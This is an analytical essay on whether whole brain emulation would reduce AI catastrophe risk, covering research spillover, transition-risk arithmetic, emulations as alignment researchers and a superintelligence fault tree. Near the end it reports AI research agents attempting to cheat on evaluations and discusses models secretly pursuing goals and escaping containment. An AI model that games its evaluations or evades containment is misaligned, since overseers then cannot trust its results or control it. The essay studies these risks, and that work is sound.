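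Bostrom calls this relationship coupling. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, people who try to build an emulation may get brain-inspired AI instead, which is probably bad. According to Eth, Bostrom thought it might be better to promote de novo AI than emulation, even if emulation were safer, just to avoid brain-inspired AI.

Eth thinks this is reasonable as a general rule but that some tools may be exceptions. He supports speeding up emulation only where this raises emulation's chance of coming first without raising brain-inspired AI's chance. That condition is stricter than the break-even ratio, which allows brain-inspired AI's chance to rise as long as emulation's rises sufficiently more.

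In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023), who also wrote the series on brain-like AGI, argues that emulation would probably arrive after artificial learners that work like the brain. Byrnes reasons that nobody can measure and simulate a brain down to the last molecule, so researchers have to understand what the brain is doing to work out which details matter. Once they understand how it learns, somebody could write a program that learns the same way. Byrnes later compared this to the 1972 video game *Pong*. The fastest modern computer can't run it in real time by simulating every transistor, but a programmer who understands the game can easily write a new version.

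Byrnes thinks emulation might take years longer than brain-like AGI, even if a complete human connectome were already available. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them, in which case engineers would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. Some memories might depend on chemistry inside the cell, which a connectome doesn't show. An adult brain has also spent decades learning to control one particular body, so it might cope badly with a simulated one. AI developers would avoid these problems because they would not be trying to preserve a particular person, and they could use artificial substitutes for any mechanism that nobody yet understood.

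### The case that partial success does harm

The 2026 forum post that calls emulation research net harmful extends the coupling argument to nearly the whole field. Its author compares emulation research with AI safety research. To make AGI safe, researchers had to learn how AGI might work, and what they published also helped people who only wanted to build it. In the author's view, this sped up AI progress without solving the safety problem.

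The argument begins with how brain research advances. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and changes that take days are harder to observe than changes that take milliseconds. Even a large, concentrated effort would therefore finish the easier parts some time before the hardest ones. Real laboratories also get expensive, noisy results first and better ones later. By contrast, an imaginary scanning project that produced no data for the first 95% of its life, then everything at once, would leave nothing for anyone else to use in the meantime.

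Partial emulations will exist well before whole ones. The author uses the term broadly, to include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or even just the methods for making one. A partial emulation only has to capture something that makes human brains powerful, and need not talk or think.

The next step in the argument is that AI developers would use these results. A commenter on the post argued that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author replied that someone else could make the mouse's cortex many times larger and train it on other tasks, and if that failed, try again with a small primate and then a chimpanzee. The author finds it hard to believe that nobody could turn an emulated chimpanzee into something superhuman this way. The commenter responded that a superintelligence built from a chimpanzee would probably be safer than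 one built from a language model. That comparison assumes the builders would preserve the chimpanzee's motives, but the author is worried about people who would not try to.

Training also tends to make a system more capable faster than it makes it more human, because useful work is much easier to reward than being human. The same difficulty arises when emulation researchers use machine learning to fill gaps in a scan. Developers could therefore get a powerful machine from a copy too incomplete to have human values.

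The author concludes that emulation research does harm until it almost completely succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 40% chance of producing partial results that AI developers can use, including a 2% chance of finishing an emulation. The project is worth doing only if the benefit of a finished emulation is more than 20 times the harm from the partial results. The true ratio could be much better or worse. The benefit also counts only if the emulation arrives before the AI that the project's earlier results helped to build.

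The argument is against the goal of emulating a human brain, not against neuroscience in general. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, because emulating a brain is so hard. But a project that could finish an emulation must have solved the dangerous parts first.

### Whether a project could keep its results secret

A single well-funded project might try to do all the research itself and publish nothing until it had a working emulation. The author thinks such a project would probably leak. Staff would change jobs, and outsiders who learned only that something was possible would find it easier to do themselves. If 200 people know the important methods for ten years, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of revealing them, the chance that nobody does is 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%.

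A project could try to avoid learning anything useful to others by copying the brain without looking for general principles and destroying its work if the copy failed. This seems unlikely to succeed, because nearly every proposal for making emulation affordable involves learning what the copy can omit, and because anyone with tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

Another idea is to copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slower changes by which it learns. The project would then have no learning rules to leak, but the emulation might resemble the person for only about half a minute. The author compares the usefulness of an emulation that resembles a person for one minute to that of a modern language model, which companies already have.

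Byrnes is slightly more hopeful about secrecy. If complete human connectomes were in storage before anyone understood the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI, emulations might arrive at almost the same time as other brain-like AGI. With very good secrecy and some luck, the world might then have a few years with emulations and no other brain-like AGI. Researchers would need to hide only the last part of their work, which is much easier than hiding decades of it.

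But secrecy would undermine two other arguments for emulation. Bostrom hoped that people would see emulation coming, and a project that hid its progress would give them little time to prepare. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended open research so that no group would get far ahead, but open publication is the easiest way for AI developers to get the results.

### When the net-harm argument would fail

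The author is not a neuroscientist, formed most of these opinions recently, and lists several ways they could be wrong. Partial emulations may be much harder for other developers to exploit than the argument assumes. If emulation turned out to be fairly easy, researchers might get from very little to a complete copy without spending long at the dangerous stage in between. A model that can't learn might still be useful. Some research, such as mapping connections, may also do more good than harm because it doesn't aim to discover how the brain learns.

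The author also argues that a race might make sense if another group had already discovered the brain's main algorithms but not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to give away, and could try to finish first by adding the human wiring data. It would have to know about the discovery and still have time to complete a scan, so the opportunity could be very brief.

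Participants in the discussion under the post also consider whether an incomplete emulation could help with safety. Copies that stayed faithful for only a limited time could work in large teams, each handling a small task and passing notes to the next. One participant gave a more than 20% chance that such teams, using copies that lasted six months, could deal with the danger from AI within five years. The author very much doubts that copies lasting two minutes or half an hour could do so, but thinks that five to ten hours begins to seem plausible and that a month would probably be enough.

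If a copy that lasted ten hours were good enough, the benefits would begin well before researchers had a perfect emulation. But a ten-hour copy must be able to remember and learn, so its builders would already need many of the mechanisms that the author fears giving to AI companies. The author also thinks a copy that lasted six months would be roughly as hard to make as one that lasted indefinitely. Useful short-lived copies would therefore shorten the harmful period but probably not remove it.

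### Mapping the circuits behind human drives

Byrnes agrees with the post's view of projects that aim to emulate a human, but disagrees with its view of connectomics. He thinks connectomics could help people build safe AI whether or not anyone emulates a person, and he hopes a map of the brain's connections would help researchers find the neurons behind compassion.

Byrnes's argument relies on the distinction he draws in his series between the learning algorithms of the cortex and a few other large regions, and the innate drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants researchers to understand the drives well before they understand the learning. If they understood the learning first, people could build brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

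Research is currently going in the order he fears. He says that almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. Those regions are also easier to understand, because the cortex has a fairly uniform structure, whereas each circuit in the hypothalamus does its own job in its own way. He estimates that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year, a rate at which 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

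A connectome would speed this up by showing which groups connect to one another, so researchers could choose the most important ones to study. Byrnes expects it to reveal much less about learning in the cortex. A wiring map records what a brain has already learned, much as the weights of a trained AI model do, but reveals little about how the brain learned it. Scientists already have a huge literature on the cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it from a mouse, with more than 500 million synapses. If these haven't revealed the learning algorithm, the same kind of map for the rest of the brain may not either.

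Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the pieces of cortex mapped so far omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They call the human feedback that today's language models partly rely on a workaround, and hope that the brain's reward circuits will give AI designers better ideas. A participant in the discussion with Byrnes had some part in creating their essay, so it is not entirely independent support.

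The distinction between drives and learning is the best reason to think that some brain research could be safer than other brain research. Companies don't need to understand human compassion to build AGI, so they have little reason to study it, and publishing an explanation of it would not help them much in building more capable AI. But a human connectome may come too late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope for" human connectomes in the 2030s. A software engineer at a connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome within roughly a decade was somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was talking about a basic human connectome in 2040 or 2050.

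Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he expected language models and their successors to stop improving before they could transform the world, which would leave time for a brain-like approach. Such a plateau looks much less likely now. If language models reach AGI first, lessons about human drives will help only if they also apply to language models, which have no hypothalamus and learn in a very different way. Byrnes argues that the work would still be worth starting because it takes decades no matter who eventually uses it. That is a good argument if AGI is far off or if governments delay it.

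### The author's answers to Byrnes

The net-harmful post concedes some of this. A project that only mapped connections would not by itself produce an emulation, and the post was not mainly about such projects. But it leaves open whether human cortex differs enough from mouse cortex for a human map to contain new ideas for AI. Emulation researchers would also map the whole brain, including the cortex, and not only the circuits behind human drives.

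The author also doubts that the safe part of the work would solve the problem. An intelligent machine may not keep its original motives as it learns and changes itself. The author thinks researchers can't understand how a mind keeps its values without understanding how intelligence works, which is the knowledge Byrnes hopes to avoid spreading. Byrnes replies that people hand the world over to each new generation without a guarantee that its values will last, and that a good disposition might be enough for AI too. The author answers that we know roughly what values the next generation will have because its members are human, but we wouldn't know this about a new kind of mind.

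They also disagree about how far to trust people who propose this sort of trade. According to the author, AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra progress in AI for the sake of a large gain in safety, with bad results that funders failed to foresee. The author compares funders to buyers at a used-car lot who know it must have a good car but can't tell which one, and so should shop elsewhere. Byrnes accepts this history but thinks funders still have to judge each proposal, giving heavy but not infinite weight to the harm of speeding up AI. He pointed out that the author had once co-written a paper on the mathematics of reasoning that an absolute rule against speeding up AI would have blocked. The author agreed, and now thinks the paper probably should not have been published.

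By the author's very rough estimate, shortening a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. This implies that each year of the pause is worth at least 0.05 percentage points. At that minimum rate, a project that shortened the pause by one day would have to improve the odds by only about 0.00014 percentage points to be worthwhile. Somebody could accept the author's values and still support a connectome if it would shorten the pause by days rather than years.

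### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulation research would bring other kinds of AI forward by about a day. The estimate comes from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote. It is based on a list of major innovations in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models, and a judgment of how much each owed to neuroscience. A generous count gives neuroscience 20% of the credit over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years, and almost nothing in the last five.

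Some of the famous examples of neuroscience contributing to AI are weaker than they look. In temporal-difference learning, a program improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. Richard Sutton developed it from psychology and mathematics, and Wolfram Schultz found dopamine neurons behaving in a similar way almost a decade later, in 1997. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, are the strongest example of AI borrowing from the brain, but from the beginning they relied on a biologically implausible kind of weight sharing. The appendix also cites a 2024 argument by Samuel Gershman that, across the standard examples, ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

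AI has also supplied tools for brain mapping. Januszewski and Jain, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, describe how these tools let researchers take on much larger mapping projects. Google worked on the fly map, so at least one leading AI company already has close contact with this research.

To get from the history to a number of days, the appendix assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of future AI progress. It then treats $100 million for emulation as 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. The resulting acceleration is

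0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. The length of time until AGI cancels out, because over a longer period there is more AI progress to speed up, but the $100 million is a smaller share of the spending.

The memo gives inconsistent figures for annual world spending on relevant neuroscience. The main text gives $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience, while the appendix uses $1–2 billion in one place and $2–4 billion in another. The lowest figure raises the estimate to about two days, which is still small.

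The spending figures are also poor evidence for the 3%. According to the appendix, AI companies would be misallocating their money if neuroscience contributed much more than its share of research spending, about 2%. But companies can read published neuroscience for free, so they may benefit a great deal from research they didn't fund.

A more serious problem is the assumption that emulation funding would have the same effect as average neuroscience funding. On the net-harm argument, emulation projects look specifically for the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. The appendix does include a 20% chance per decade of a sudden breakthrough that saves AI developers five years. If a $100 million project raised the chance of such a breakthrough by one percentage point, the expected acceleration would be 0.01 × 5 years, or about 18 days. The one-point increase is invented, but a small chance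 of a large discovery could easily matter more than the average effect.

The post arguing that emulation research is net harmful agrees that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. The historical record can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect little transfer up to now. It does show that ordinary brain research can continue for decades without contributing much to AI.

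Investors are now betting that this will change. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than language models. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Thomas Reardon, who led work on a wristband controller at Meta, was raising the money. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* quotes a Wired report that the company hopes to find a core algorithm in the brain and build AI that learns continuously.

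Flourish is a well-funded buyer for useful brain data, but the data may not turn out to be useful. Its $500 million would fund emulation research for more than ten years at the present rate. If the company finds the algorithm by itself, emulation research will have added little to the danger. If it needs better scans or models of neurons than it can produce, emulation researchers might supply them.

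### Whether AI companies would need the help

Some participants in the discussion think that spillover from emulation research hardly matters, because AI companies are improving their models quickly without any brain data. They argue that if governments stop AI research, companies won't be able to use the results, and if governments don't, companies will build superintelligence anyway. One participant also noted that researchers can read every number inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks, so a complete record of a brain might leave them just as puzzled.

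The author answers the last point well by arguing that companies could train a copied piece of brain without understanding it, just as they train language models now. The author also argues that it is contradictory to believe AI companies would gain nothing. People want emulations because they expect them to do something that other AI can't. If they are right, a project close to an emulation would already have put some of that ability into a computer, where others could use it. This argument is persuasive if the ability is intelligence. Someone who wants emulations only for their human motives could answer that companies have shown little interest in copying those.

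The importance of spillover therefore depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider quite likely, no emulation project can do much to hasten it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, which would still leave spillover little time to matter. The net-harmful post considers AGI more likely than not to be over 20 years away, which would leave plenty of time for brain research to make a difference. Byrnes puts the chance of AGI taking that long somewhat below 50%.

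A moratorium would also give emulation research more time to speed up other kinds of AI. The author fears that emulation research would become AGI research in disguise, producing the new algorithms that the ban was supposed to prevent. Regulators can monitor large collections of chips, but have little hope of monitoring everyone who tests a new idea on a small computer. Byrnes adds that researchers working on alternatives to language models often sincerely believe their work is safer. They could present themselves as allies of a campaign against language models, and regulators might believe them. Emulation needs a long moratorium if it is to come first, but that is also when spillover from emulation research could do the most damage.

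### Eth's neural probes

To address the coupling problem, Eth proposed supporting tools that emulation needs more than brain-inspired AI does. He suggested nanoscale neural probes, which could measure activity inside neurons and synapses in a living brain. He thought emulation was unlikely without them, because much of the brain's information processing happens on that scale. Electron microscopes show structure but not activity, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes on single cells can follow only a few neurons at a time. Designers of brain-inspired AI might discover the general principles they need without such detail.

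Eth admitted that probes would also help brain-inspired AI to overtake de novo AI. He argued that they might still make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first, because it was probably in a closer race with emulation than with de novo AI. Suppose brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2060, emulation in 2062, and de novo AI in either 2045 or 2080, with equal probability. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive in 2056, a year before brain-inspired AI, whose chance of coming first would fall from 50% to zero. But the probes would not change which kind came first if de novo AI were certain to arrive before 2045, and present forecasts put it much earlier than that.

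Newer scanning methods have made part of the proposal outdated. Expansion microscopy works on dead tissue, but technicians can add antibodies that show which kinds of receptor a synapse has. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, they can identify four to six targets in one pass and up to 20 with repeated staining. A project could map much of the brain's structure and some of its chemistry this way without putting probes in anyone's head. X-ray imaging is less advanced. It can resolve details under 40 nanometres without slicing the tissue, but at present speeds it would take millions of years to image a human brain. DNA barcoding, also less advanced, would label each neuron with its own genetic sequence, but it requires infecting a living brain with viruses.

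None of these can follow a synapse as it changes. The best light microscopes for living brains resolve details of about a thousandth of a millimetre, and only to a depth of about one millimetre. Schons also lists recordings of brain activity as a requirement for emulation, so Eth was right that structure is not enough. Probes could still be valuable for studying plasticity.

Spillover is most worrying in research on plasticity. A device that showed how millions of synapses change as an animal learns would be an excellent way to discover the brain's learning rules, which Byrnes wants people to discover as late as possible. Eth judged the probes by how much detail each route needs. But if the learning rules turn out to be fairly simple, brain-inspired AI could gain as much from the probes as emulation would.

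Improving brain scanning looks safer than improving probes or models of neurons. Artificial neurons behave so differently from real ones that a copy of the brain's wiring might be of little use to an AI company. But a company might train a network to imitate brain recordings without copying the wiring, much as language models learn to imitate text. Emulation researchers will collect these recordings for decades before they finish, and somebody will probably try to train AI on them.

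| Research | Why emulation needs it | What other AI developers might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring maps of whole brains | To copy a particular person's connections | Probably little about learning, but possibly training data |
| Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem | To copy innate drives | Ideas for safer rewards, and little extra capability |
| Recordings of brain activity | To fit and test models | Training data for AI that imitates brains |
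| Rules of plasticity, including by nanoscale probes | To let the emulation learn and remember | Possibly the brain's learning algorithm |
| Computing power | To run the emulation | Larger AI systems of every kind |

Emulation researchers need to understand plasticity, the way connections in the brain change with learning, but they could leave it until last. If whole-brain scans were ready before anyone knew the rules of plasticity, the first emulation would follow their discovery sooner, and AI companies would have less time to use them in other kinds of AI. The disadvantage is that emulation could then arrive with very little warning.

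## The later step from emulations to more powerful AI

Even if emulations came first and did no harm, somebody would probably still build a more powerful AI. An emulation is limited by the brain it copies, which evolution had to make out of living cells and fit inside a skull. Eth thinks editing might make an emulation cleverer than anyone alive, but he expects de novo AI to have a higher ceiling and to improve faster. Bostrom suggests that emulations might surpass people only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI might use all the available computing power to run one giant mind.

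Emulated researchers could design such an AI themselves. The only alternative Salamon could see was a permanent stop to research. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says the age of emulations may last only a year or two before something else happens, though he doesn't know what. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience this as one or two thousand years.

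### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom objects that if emulation comes first, people must survive two dangerous changes, the arrival of emulations and then of a more powerful AI. If de novo AI comes first and goes well, people face only one, because a friendly superintelligence could manage any emulations that came later. 80,000 Hours concludes that total risk could therefore be higher if emulation comes first.

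Let s be the risk of catastrophe while emulations are the leading technology, and let t be the risk of the later transition in a world that gets that far. Emulation's total risk, the r of the earlier calculation, is then

r = s + (1 − s)t

The second term includes 1 − s because the later transition matters only if the world has survived the first stage. If d is the risk of going directly to de novo AI, emulation first is safer when

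t < (d − s)/(1 − s)

If s is 0.04 and d is 0.20, for example, emulation first is safer only if t is below about 0.167. To bring emulation's total risk down to 0.10, the figure in the earlier example, t must be about 0.0625, which is less than a third of the direct risk. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values of s.

| Risk while emulations lead (s) | Later risk at which emulation first only equals direct AI | Later risk needed for a total of 0.10 |
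|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.192 | 0.091 |
| 0.04 | 0.167 | 0.0625 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.059 | Impossible |

A safe emulation stage is therefore not enough. If emulations did nothing to make the later transition safer, t would equal d, and developing emulations first would be worse however small s was. But emulations, unlike nanotechnology, could work on the problem, so they might do a lot to make superintelligence safer.

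The direct route may also involve more than one transition. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan for aligning superintelligence, in which each generation of AI helps researchers check that the next one is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Every handover risks a fatal mistake. Ten handovers with a 2.2% risk each would produce a total risk of about 0.20. The comparison is fair only if d covers all of them, because an estimate for the first AGI alone would understate the direct route's risk.

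The later transition might also never happen. If a world of emulations had only an even chance of ever building more powerful AI, developing emulation first would keep its advantage in the main example for values of t up to 0.33. But a permanent halt would need a government that could enforce it everywhere and never lose power. People who count permanent totalitarianism as a catastrophe would have to add the risk of such a government to s.

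### How long emulations should wait

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk that help explain how s and t are connected. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes with a particular change, like crossing a minefield, where going twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. The later transition is mostly a step risk, and preparation can reduce it. The emulation era has a step risk at the start and then a state risk every year from wars, coups and other instability.

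Waiting before building more powerful AI therefore lowers t but raises s. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the arrival of emulations carries a risk of 0.04, each calendar year afterwards adds a risk of 0.01, and the risk of the later transition starts at 0.20 and is halved every five years by safety work.

| Calendar years with emulations | s | t | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
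| 4 | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.184 |
| 8 | 0.114 | 0.066 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.225 |

Total risk here is lowest with a wait of about eight years, and after twenty years it is almost back to where it began. Faster emulations could reduce it further by finishing the same safety work in fewer calendar years, leaving less time for a war or coup. Speed would not help with dangers that grow with the emulations' own experience, such as a slow change in their values.

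### What a head start would buy

Salamon imagined an arms race in which competitors neglect safety to save time, and one of them reaches emulation first. Her example of a lead was the atomic bomb, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leader's emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, four years would give them four thousand years to design safer AI. At the fivefold speed estimated in 2026, they would have only twenty years.

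Twenty years would still be valuable. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that people had discovered most of the best ideas for controlling a superintelligence within the previous decade or so, which makes twenty years comparable to the whole history of the subject. Many emulations could also work at once, which would add researcher-years but help less with problems where each idea depends on the one before.

Both figures are based on the assumption that research consists entirely of thinking. Much of today's alignment research involves training a model and waiting to see how it behaves, and a training run takes just as long when the researcher waiting for it thinks faster. In the next table, human researchers spend a given share of their time waiting for experiments, and emulations speed up only the rest.

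| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Value of a four-year lead at 5× speed | Value at 1,000× speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 4,000 years |
| 10% | 14 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.0 years |

If experiments take up even a tenth of the time, Salamon's four thousand years shrink to forty. If they take up half, it hardly matters whether emulations run at five times human speed or a thousand. Each emulation would also tie up thousands of chips that the experiments could use to train and test models.

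Salamon saw an advantage in computers seeming slow to emulations. Normally, faster hardware makes it easier for someone with little skill to build a dangerous AI, while the people trying to stop them think no faster. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they studied would not seem to be getting faster. If an AI took a week to improve itself dramatically, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have about 19 subjective years to notice and respond. At five times human speed, they would have only five weeks.

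The lead could also be much shorter than four years. It has to be a lead over every group that could build a more powerful AI, including groups without emulations. If emulation came first because a treaty had held back machine learning, some companies might need only months to reach AGI once the treaty failed. A three-month lead would give emulations running at fivefold speed at most fifteen months of working time, and less if they had to wait for experiments. Rivals could also steal an emulation or hire away the people who built it.

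A gradual transition to emulations might make this problem worse. *Superintelligence 27* notes that a slow change gives people more opportunity to control the technology but also makes it more likely that many groups end up with comparable power. These groups might restrain one another while emulations are the leading technology, which would lower s. But any of them could decide to build something more powerful, which would raise t. Salamon's argument is strongest when one careful project is far ahead, but a project could also seize power most easily in that situation.

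### Whether safety research would gain more than AI research

Emulated researchers could work on making AI more capable as well as safer. To show why general acceleration may not help, Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, which would change only when events happen. If emulations doubled the pace of all research, people would have half as long to prepare but would get the same amount of preparation done.

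For t to fall, emulations would have to help safety research more than capability research. In his discussion of human cognitive enhancement, Bostrom gives two reasons why greater intelligence might do this, and both could apply to emulations that were faster or cleverer than people. The first is that controlling a superintelligence depends more on foresight and theory, while building one depends more on trial and error. Extra thinking would then help safety research more, and the time experiments take would mainly slow capability research. The second is that it takes foresight to see that the control problem matters, so a more intelligent society is more likely to work on it.

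The first reason was more convincing in 2014. Safety researchers have since come to rely heavily on experiments, and very few of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about systems that are safe by design. If alignment remains experimental, emulations will have to wait for computers to run their experiments in both alignment and capability research. Bowkis and colleagues add a reason to expect the opposite of what Bostrom hoped. Capability researchers can usually check their progress against a benchmark and try again, whereas alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it causes a disaster. With clearer feedback, capability researchers may improve much more quickly than equally fast alignment researchers.

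Experiments are less of a problem if alignment eventually needs a deep theory. A thousand years of uninterrupted thought might produce one, and present safety research might then look crude. Nobody knows whether such a theory exists, and emulations running at five times human speed would need two centuries to do that much thinking.

A leading project could also choose to work only on safety. This is a better answer to the universal accelerator objection than a general claim about the two kinds of research, because the project itself can direct the speedup toward safety. But it works only while the project is far enough ahead to ignore its rivals. Under the kind of competition Hanson describes, an employer would put its emulations on whatever work paid best.

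### Emulations as alignment researchers

Eth accepts that the later transition to more powerful AI would probably be much more dangerous than the arrival of emulations. He still prefers emulation first because people could upload someone unusually intelligent and ethical, and many copies of that person could then take charge of building de novo AI safely. He argues that if such a team could not do it, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed.

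Even so, t might not be lower than d, because an able team under severe pressure could do worse than a less able one with plenty of time. Hanson expects emulations to be patient and careful, and Eth also cites his predictions that they would be better coordinated than people today and prepare more for big disasters. All of this would help, but Eth acknowledges that the emulation economy could also produce a tighter race, in which companies treat safeguards as luxuries. The selection that makes emulations good at their jobs would also make them good at capability research.

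Coordination is the part of Eth's case that depends least on speed. If several groups of emulations could make agreements and check that everyone was keeping them, they might delay more powerful AI until they were ready for it. Copies of one person might trust one another more easily than rival companies do. But the copies would work for different owners, and each owner could edit its own.

Eth also suggests that emulations could help teach an AI human values. Some methods have the AI observe people or learn from their feedback, and fast emulations could provide more behavior and feedback in a given time. He also revives the proposal to connect an AI to a nervous system, since an AI should be easier to link to a virtual brain than to living tissue, and a fast emulation might keep up with the AI. However, an emulation running at five times human speed would still hold back a much faster AI,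 and while emulations remain expensive, collecting feedback from living people would be far cheaper.

Emulations could also change which kind of AI comes next. Eth admits that they might make brain-inspired AI easier to build, because a working emulation is a brain that engineers can take apart and modify. He hopes that clever emulations would avoid this route, and that their fast thinking might make it easier to wait for de novo AI. Suppose the later transition has a risk of 0.35 if brain-inspired AI comes next and 0.10 if emulated researchers carefully build de novo AI. In the main example, where t has to stay below 0.167, emulation first would then be worse than direct AI if brain-inspired AI had more than about a 27% chance of coming next. Even a team that is very good at building de novo AI could fail to reduce total risk if somebody else took the quicker, brain-inspired route.

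*Superintelligence 27* reports two further reasons for hope from Bostrom. The later transition should be less explosive, because the new AI would arrive in a world that already had many fast minds. The AI should also be easier to control if the minds in charge are closer to it in ability. Much of this depends on emulations being numerous, fast or enhanced, and the first ones may be none of these. Even with these points, Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but that its effect on total risk is unclear.

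### Whether ordinary AI could do the same work

When Salamon and Eth made their arguments, emulations looked like a plausible way to get large numbers of fast alignment researchers. Language models now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, much as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. A group of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. An hour of an emulated researcher's work would cost several hundred times as much on the 2026 estimates.

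That result vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, was more encouraging. Claude looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. On deception, its methods closed an average of 85% of the gap between a small model's original score and a perfect one, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's. Claude could also test and revise its ideas, making more than 150 attempts in one run, while the humans could not revise theirs. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

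Anthropic also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This is close to the job Eth wanted emulations to do, in which a less capable mind makes a more capable one safer. But the researchers measured success with benchmarks for known problems, and did not check whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

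Bowkis and colleagues explain why good results on such tasks may not extend to the most important decisions. Those decisions require judging what a test on today's model implies about a more powerful one, and how much confidence a large body of related evidence justifies. These questions have no clear standard of success, and people are systematically bad at judging the answers. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that its reviewers miss. It may also make mistakes that no human would, or offer arguments that no human can follow. A company could then release a dangerous AI while sincerely believing it was safe, even if none of the AI researchers had tried to deceive anyone.

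An accurate emulation of a good researcher would avoid some of these problems. It would make human mistakes, its colleagues could follow its reasoning, and it would not have learned its trade by maximising reviewers' approval. The last advantage would disappear if its owner ran many copies and kept those that produced the most pleasing results. But emulations would share some weaknesses with AI researchers. They too could produce more work than reviewers could check properly, and copies of one person would tend to have the same blind spots. If ten independent reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing an error, all ten would miss it about six times in a million, but ten copies of one reviewer might all miss it nearly 30% of the time.

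AI agents that do research have a similar problem. In Anthropic's later experiment, 98% of the agents' proposed methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. A mixed team of living people, several different emulations and several kinds of AI might catch more errors than any of them alone. Emulation would make more human judgement available, but that judgement would still be unreliable on the hardest questions.

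Even imperfect AI researchers would weaken the case for emulation by making the direct route safer. In the main example, d was 0.20, so emulations had to make the later transition at least a sixth less risky than direct AI. If AI researchers halved d to 0.10 while s stayed at 0.04, emulation first would be safer only with t below 0.0625, so emulations would have to cut the remaining risk by at least three-eighths. Emulations could use the same AI researchers, but to justify the extra transition they would have to reduce the risk further than those researchers already had.

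## Estimating the comparison under uncertainty

Most of the risk figures in these calculations are invented, because nobody has emulated a person or built an AGI and watched what it did. Some methods can still show which quantities a decision depends on and whether better evidence about them would be worth gathering, though none can replace the missing observations.

### Emulation in a fault tree

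Engineers often use fault trees to estimate the chance of nuclear power plant accidents that have hardly ever happened. A fault tree has the accident at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath. Events are joined by an AND gate if all of them have to happen, and by an OR gate if one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence.

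Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to occur. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself, somebody must create the AI that starts this process, and attempts to contain it must fail. People must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on its goals.

Emulation falls under the second condition. A project could create the first AI through a new design, through emulation or in some other way, so an OR gate joins these routes. The emulation route has an AND gate below it because engineers must scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital description of its network, and simulate the result. If they manage all three, the emulation could start improving itself by moving to more and faster hardware. It would cause a catastrophe only if the other five conditions also held.

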